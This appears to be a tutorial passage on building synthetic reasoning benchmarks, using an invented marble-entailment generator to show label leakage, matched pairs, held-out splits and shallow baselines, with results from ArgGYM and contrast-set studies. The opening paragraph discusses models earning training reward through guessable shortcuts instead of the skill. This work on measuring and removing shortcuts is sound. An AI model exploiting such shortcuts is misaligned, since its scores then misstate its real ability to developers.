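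How much reward a model can earn without the skill best explains the results. The exact answer to a long arithmetic problem and the roles of eight people are hard to guess, and training on such problems transferred. Yes-or-no questions about a conversation are easier to guess, and HiToM's templates seem to have made some of its answers predictable. Only the experiment with the two train checkers changed the available shortcut and kept everything else the same. The shortcut disappeared when it stopped earning a reward, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model then did better on other kinds of problem. Training Qwen2.5-7B on belief stories with and without a predictable order of departures, then testing both versions on OpenToM, would help show whether removing a shortcut improves transfer.

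## Designing a generator and its test splits: a worked example

It is best to remove shortcuts from a generator before anyone trains or tests a model on its items. Even a generator with one template can contain several shortcuts. In an invented example, each item has the premise "The box holds more than *n* marbles" and the hypothesis "The box holds more than *m* marbles", and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

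A box with more than 40 marbles must have more than 37, but not necessarily more than 43. For whole numbers *m* and *n*, the premise "the box has more than *n* marbles" entails the hypothesis "the box has more than *m* marbles" exactly when *m* ≤ *n*. A program can therefore label every item correctly with a single comparison, but choosing the numbers is harder.

### Three ways to draw two numbers

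Version 1 draws *n* and *m* independently from 1 to 100. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 5,050 are entailed, so the labels are almost balanced. But the share of entailed items for a given *m* is (101 − *m*)/100, which is 91% when *m* is 10 and 11% when *m* is 90. A model that never reads the premise can get 7,500 of the 10,000 pairs right by answering "entailed" only when *m* is 50 or less. A model that sees only *n* can also reach 75%.

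Version 2 draws *m* from 2 to 100, then flips a coin to choose the label before drawing *n*. If the label is "entailed", it draws *n* from *m* to 100. Otherwise, it draws *n* from 1 to *m* − 1. A model can no longer predict the label from *m* alone, because each value of *m* has a 50% chance of either label.

Unfortunately, *n* has become more informative. When *m* is 90, half the items must be entailed, and all of those have an *n* between 90 and 100. Version 1 rarely produced such items. For a given *n*, the relative weights of the two labels are

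entailed: 1/(101 − 2) + 1/(101 − 3) + … + 1/(101 − *n*)

not entailed: 1/*n* + 1/(*n* + 1) + … + 1/99

When *n* is 75, the weight is 1.36 for entailed items and 0.29 for the rest, so 82% of the items are entailed, compared with 75% in version 1. The entailed weight is larger whenever *n* is above 50. A model that sees only *n* has an accuracy of 84.8%, which is the sum of the larger weight for every *n* divided by 2 × 99.

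Version 3 controls the gap between the numbers. It draws *n* from 11 to 90 and a gap *d* from 1 to 10, then flips a coin to set *m* to *n* − *d* or *n* + *d*. Both labels are equally likely for every *n*. At the ends of the range, *m* still leaks a little information about the label, because an *m* below 11 can come only from subtraction and an *m* above 90 only from addition. Guessing the label from *m* alone can get at most 910 of the 1,600 possible items right.

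| Version | Entailed items | Accuracy seeing only *m* | Accuracy seeing only *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: independent numbers | 50.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2: label first | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.8% |
| 3: controlled gap | 50.0% | 56.9% | 50.0% |

No sampler can get both columns to exactly 50% with this template and a limited range of numbers. Suppose one did, and let *M* be the largest *m* it draws. Half the items with *m* = *M* would be entailed, so some *n* would have to be at least *M*. Half the items with the largest *n* would not be entailed, so some *m* would have to be larger than that *n*, and therefore larger than *M*, which contradicts the choice of *M*.

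A wider range for *n* makes the leak smaller. If the largest gap is *D* and *n* can take *W* values, with *W* much larger than *D*, the accuracy from *m* alone is 50% + (*D* + 1)/(2*W*). Here that is 50% + 11/160, or about 56.9%. Drawing *n* from 11 to 990 would reduce it to about 50.6%.

Version 3 has no equal numbers or gaps above 10, so a model could master it without being able to compare 20 with 80. But small gaps are better for detecting careless comparison. Suppose a model drops the last digit of each number before comparing them, and answers "entailed" if the results are equal. It would score 95.6% on version 1 but 77.5% on version 3, where the two numbers have the same tens digit 45% of the time.

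### Matched pairs

Version 3 is easy to turn into matched pairs, which are two items that differ by one small edit and have different labels. For every *n* and *d*, the program writes one hypothesis with *n* − *d* and one with *n* + *d*. If *n* is 40 and *d* is 3, the premise contains "more than 40" in both items, and the hypotheses contain "more than 37" and "more than 43". A model then can't predict the label from *n* alone, even in a small sample, where coin flips might favour one label.

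The test's maker can also give credit only when a model gets both items in a pair right, as with the constructed twins in satisfiability tests. The rule "entailed if *m* is 50 or less" gets 56.9% of version 3's items right, but it gets both items in a pair right only if one *m* is at most 50 and the other is above 50. That is true of 110 of the 800 pairs, or 14%, while random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

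*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to ten existing test sets. Experts made small edits to test items, usually changing the correct answer. For instance, they changed "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" in a question about the order of events. The edited versions of an item form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on that set if it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

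The models of the time scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items. Researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower, so extra difficulty probably explains only a small part of the models' losses.

A low consistency score needs more care to interpret, because a model has to get several answers right at once. BERT got 93.8% of the original film reviews right and 84.2% of the edited ones. If its errors on the two sets were independent, it would get both versions of a review right 79.0% of the time. The actual figure was 77.8%, so consistency adds little here to what the two accuracy scores already show.

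Consistency, the share of pairs in which a program gets both the original and the edited sentence right, adds more information for a grammar task in which the program had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" describes the demanding, while in "demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" describes the talks. The program got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones right. If its errors were independent, consistency would be 29.8%, but it was only 17.3%, which suggests that the program often gave the same answer to both sentences.

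Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits by hand, which took one to three minutes each for most datasets. They argue that a program can't usually make edits that change the correct answer unless it can already do the task. A generator with a solver can make such edits, because the solver can label any edited item.

An edit should also change only one thing, which can be hard to do. In ArgGYM, Deveci and colleagues' benchmark about arguments and counter-arguments, two tasks start from the same arguments and ask the model to overturn the same claim, but one also lets the model add strict rules, which have no exceptions. Everything allowed in the ordinary task is still allowed, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 86.7% to 60.0%. The score of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, rose from 20.8% to 44.2%.

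Besides the extra option, the paired tasks differ in how long an answer may be. The limit is twice the length of the shortest solution the generator has established. Strict rules shorten that solution by one step in 112 of the 120 pairs, which lowers the limit by two steps. Gemini may therefore have lost points for long answers that would have passed in the ordinary task.

### The shortcut that better sampling can't remove

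All three versions of the marble generator share a larger flaw. A model can score 100% on every version by answering "entailed" whenever the first number is at least as large as the second, without reading the words "more than". CLadder's treatment-effect questions have a similar flaw, because a model can nearly always answer them without using the causal graph.

A second template, with "fewer than" in both sentences, fixes this. It also turns each matched pair into a set of four:

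| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40 | More than 37 | Entailed |
| More than 40 | More than 43 | Not entailed |
| Fewer than 40 | Fewer than 37 | Not entailed |
| Fewer than 40 | Fewer than 43 | Entailed |

A model that only compares the numbers now gets exactly two of the four right, and so does a model that reads only the words.

The second template also hides the old leak without removing it. A low *m* now favours "entailed" with "more than" and "not entailed" with "fewer than", so *m* alone no longer predicts the label. But a baseline given the whole hypothesis still scores 56.9%, because it can combine *m* with the wording.

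### What each held-out split reveals

Suppose a model trains on 10,000 random items from version 3, with only the "more than" template, and scores 100% on newly generated items. Version 3 has only 1,600 different items, so the model has already seen about 99.8% of them in training. It could therefore answer almost every item in a same-generator test from memory.

The table shows the percentage scores that four imaginary models would get on several splits. For the withheld pairs, the programmer removes some combinations of *n* and *m* from the training data. The other splits change the numbers or the template.

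| What the model does | New items from version 3 | Withheld pairs | Numbers from 201 to 300 | Gaps of 11 to 20 | "Fewer than" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recalls the answer for each pair of numbers, and guesses on new pairs | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Drops the last digit, compares, and guesses on ties | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 100 | 22.5 |
| Compares the numbers and ignores the words | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

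The split with larger gaps doesn't reveal the weakness of the model that drops the last digit, even though it looks like a harder test. Two numbers that differ by at least 10 still differ without their last digits, so this model gets every example in the split right.

The higher range also has a flaw, because a model that reads only the last two digits would get all but one of the 1,600 possible items right. The exception is the item with 290 and 300. The range should include many pairs such as 195 and 203, where the hundreds digit changes.

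Only the new template detects the model that ignores the words, but it also tests whether a model has learned what "fewer than" means, so a low score could have another cause. A score near 0% would be strong evidence that the model still applies the old number rule, while a score near 50% could mean that it hasn't learned the phrase.

Holding out words, for example by testing on coins in a purse, is the easiest split to make, and it's worth including because it takes almost no work. It would catch a model that can answer only about marbles, but all four models in the table would score the same as before, so a good result would be weak evidence that a model has learned the skill.

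Holding out a second generator, preferably written by a different programmer, can expose regularities that the first programmer never thought of. But a drop in score is harder to explain because many things change at once, and a good score isn't conclusive either. A random forest that used only surface features did well on both CLadder and CounterBench, its independent replacement.

It's useful to have some test splits that change one thing and at least one that changes many. When Rozen and colleagues tested BERT on new number ranges, they kept the sentence templates and changed only the numbers and the words in the other slots. When they held out templates, they repeated the experiment with five different divisions so that the result didn't depend on which templates were in the test.

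### ArgGYM's splits

ArgGYM's twelve tasks each have 15 levels, which differ in features such as how long the arguments are and how many of them interact. Deveci and colleagues trained a model on 82 of the 144 combinations of task and level in levels 1 to 12. They could then test it separately on the combinations used in training, unused combinations from the same levels, and levels 13 to 15.

| Test items | Before training | After training |
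|---|---|---|
| Practised combinations | 30.3% | 66.0% |
| Other combinations in levels 1 to 12 | 15.5% | 45.2% |
| Levels 13 to 15 | 6.2% | 38.4% |

The model learned more than how to solve the combinations it practised. But all the items come from the same code and use the same kind of symbols, so testing on these splits is more like changing the number range than changing the generator. Deveci and colleagues also point out that they chose the training combinations partly because the original model sometimes succeeded on them, so practice was not the only difference between those combinations and the rest.

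The results by type of task are stronger evidence against simple label guessing. In six tasks, the model must change a set of arguments so that particular claims become accepted or rejected. A program makes the proposed change and checks the outcome, so there is no label to guess. Success on these tasks rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, while success on the six analysis tasks rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. The model could still have learned a method that suits this generator's problems.

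Deveci and colleagues had used the original model's scores on the public test to help choose the training combinations, so they based the main result on another 1,440 items that they hadn't used for that choice. The trained model scored 53.3% on those items and 52.7% on the public test, so reusing the public test apparently hadn't inflated the model's score much.

### Running shallow baselines before release

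Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that in a fully controlled benchmark, a classifier that sees only single words and pairs of words should agree with the correct labels no more often than chance. They measure agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa and count values above 0.2 as detectable. The best single-number guess has a kappa of 0.50 on version 1, 0.70 on version 2 and 0.14 on version 3.

Version 3 passes by that standard, even though comparing the numbers without reading the words gives a kappa of 1. The threshold is informative only about the baselines that have been tried. For the marble generator, a sensible list of baseline inputs would include each number alone, each sentence alone, both numbers without the words, and the words without the numbers. A baseline given the words and both numbers has all the information needed to reason correctly, so its success would not reveal a flaw.

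Baselines can also help in setting rewards. On four of ArgGYM's tasks, a partly correct answer earned the model some reward during training. Deveci and colleagues first found the score *b* of the best fixed answer that ignores the problem. An incomplete answer with score *s* then earned

0.3 × max(0, (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*))

If the fixed answer scores 0.5, an answer that scores 0.7 earns 0.12 and one that scores 0.5 earns nothing. A model therefore gains nothing by learning the most common answer.

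It's better to fix a leaky set by changing the sampling and running the baselines again than by deleting the items that a baseline gets right. On version 1, deletion would remove the 7,500 pairs that the rule "entailed if *m* is 50 or less" labels correctly. In the remaining 2,500, every pair with *m* of 50 or less is "not entailed" and every other pair is "entailed", so the opposite rule would score 100%.

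Practical filtering methods are more careful than this, but they remove only the cues that the filtering model can find. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes an arms race in which dataset makers filter out easy items and larger models soon solve the rest. On HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, the best score rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that larger models find subtler cues, though the rise could also reflect better understanding.

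### Publishing or withholding the generator

Publishing a generator lets other people check the templates, repeat the results and look for shortcuts. The audit of CLadder would have been much harder without the code. But it also lets anyone train on the generator's output, deliberately or by accident. Clarke and colleagues suspect that combining a generator with public examples may be incompatible with testing powerful models.

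They see three ways forward. The first is to build a generator whose regularities all hold in the real world too, which they consider unlikely unless it uses real systems. The second is to withhold both the generator and its data. The third, if neither is practical, is to always compare language models with a simple trained baseline, as they did in their audit.

If the answer key is private, nobody else can find errors in it, and readers have to trust that its maker ran the baselines. Testing a model through a company's servers still reveals the questions to that company. A compromise is to publish one generator for training and inspection, and keep a second one for the same skill private except to independent auditors.

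Deveci and colleagues published a fixed test of 1,440 items, along with the generators and the answer checkers. The fixed test lets researchers compare models on identical problems, and the generators can supply new ones. As more developers train models on the generators' output, high scores on ArgGYM will become harder to interpret, even on new items.

### Reporting by template and by setting

The model that drops the last digit scores 50% on version 3 pairs with the same tens and 100% on pairs with different tens. Reporting these scores separately reveals the problem, whereas the overall score of 77.5% might look like imperfect arithmetic. The generator can save the template, the numbers and the gap with each item so that scores can be split this way. Separate scores also make readers less likely to treat thousands of items from two templates as thousands of independent tests.

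ArgGYM's results show that even a single task's score can hide a lot. In one task, the model must explain why a claim fails. Half the items use a "last-link" rule, under which an argument's strength normally depends on its last uncertain steps, and half use a "weakest-link" rule, under which earlier steps can also matter.

| Model | Whole task | Last-link items | Weakest-link items |
|---|---|---|---|
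| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.5% | 100.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.8% | 28.3% | 73.3% |

The two models look similar on the whole task but have opposite strengths. Each half has only 60 items, but chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. The generator made the two halves separately, so they may differ in ways other than the rule. Giving the models the same arguments under both rules would show how much the rule itself matters.

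### What no design can guarantee

The four marble items about "more than 40" and "fewer than 40" have the same structure as an example that Schwartz and Stanovsky use to show the limits of balancing. Neither the wording nor the order of the numbers predicts the label by itself, but together they determine it. If a programmer balanced that combination too, half of the labels would be wrong, leaving nothing to learn.

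Balancing only single words isn't enough either. In another of their examples, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise the four phrases and then wrongly call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that balancing a dataset can't remove every misleading correlation, though they accept that it removes some and can improve generalisation. They also argue that models need some default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive gifts. The need for defaults matters less for a logic generator, because its items should contain everything needed for the answer.

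The designer of a logic generator also has the advantage of knowing exactly which combination of features should determine the label. In the marble generator, the wording and the order of the numbers should together predict the label, and everything else should be as uninformative as possible. But nobody can list every other feature, and balancing many features at once by discarding items quickly becomes wasteful.

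As Gardner and colleagues note, no contrast set can include every possible edit of an item, so even a perfect score on every split wouldn't prove that a model has the general skill. A model could pass all the marble tests and still fail on numbers in the thousands, or on a phrase such as "no fewer than". A perfect score would support a claim only about the wordings, number ranges and gaps that were tested, and each further claim would need its own items.
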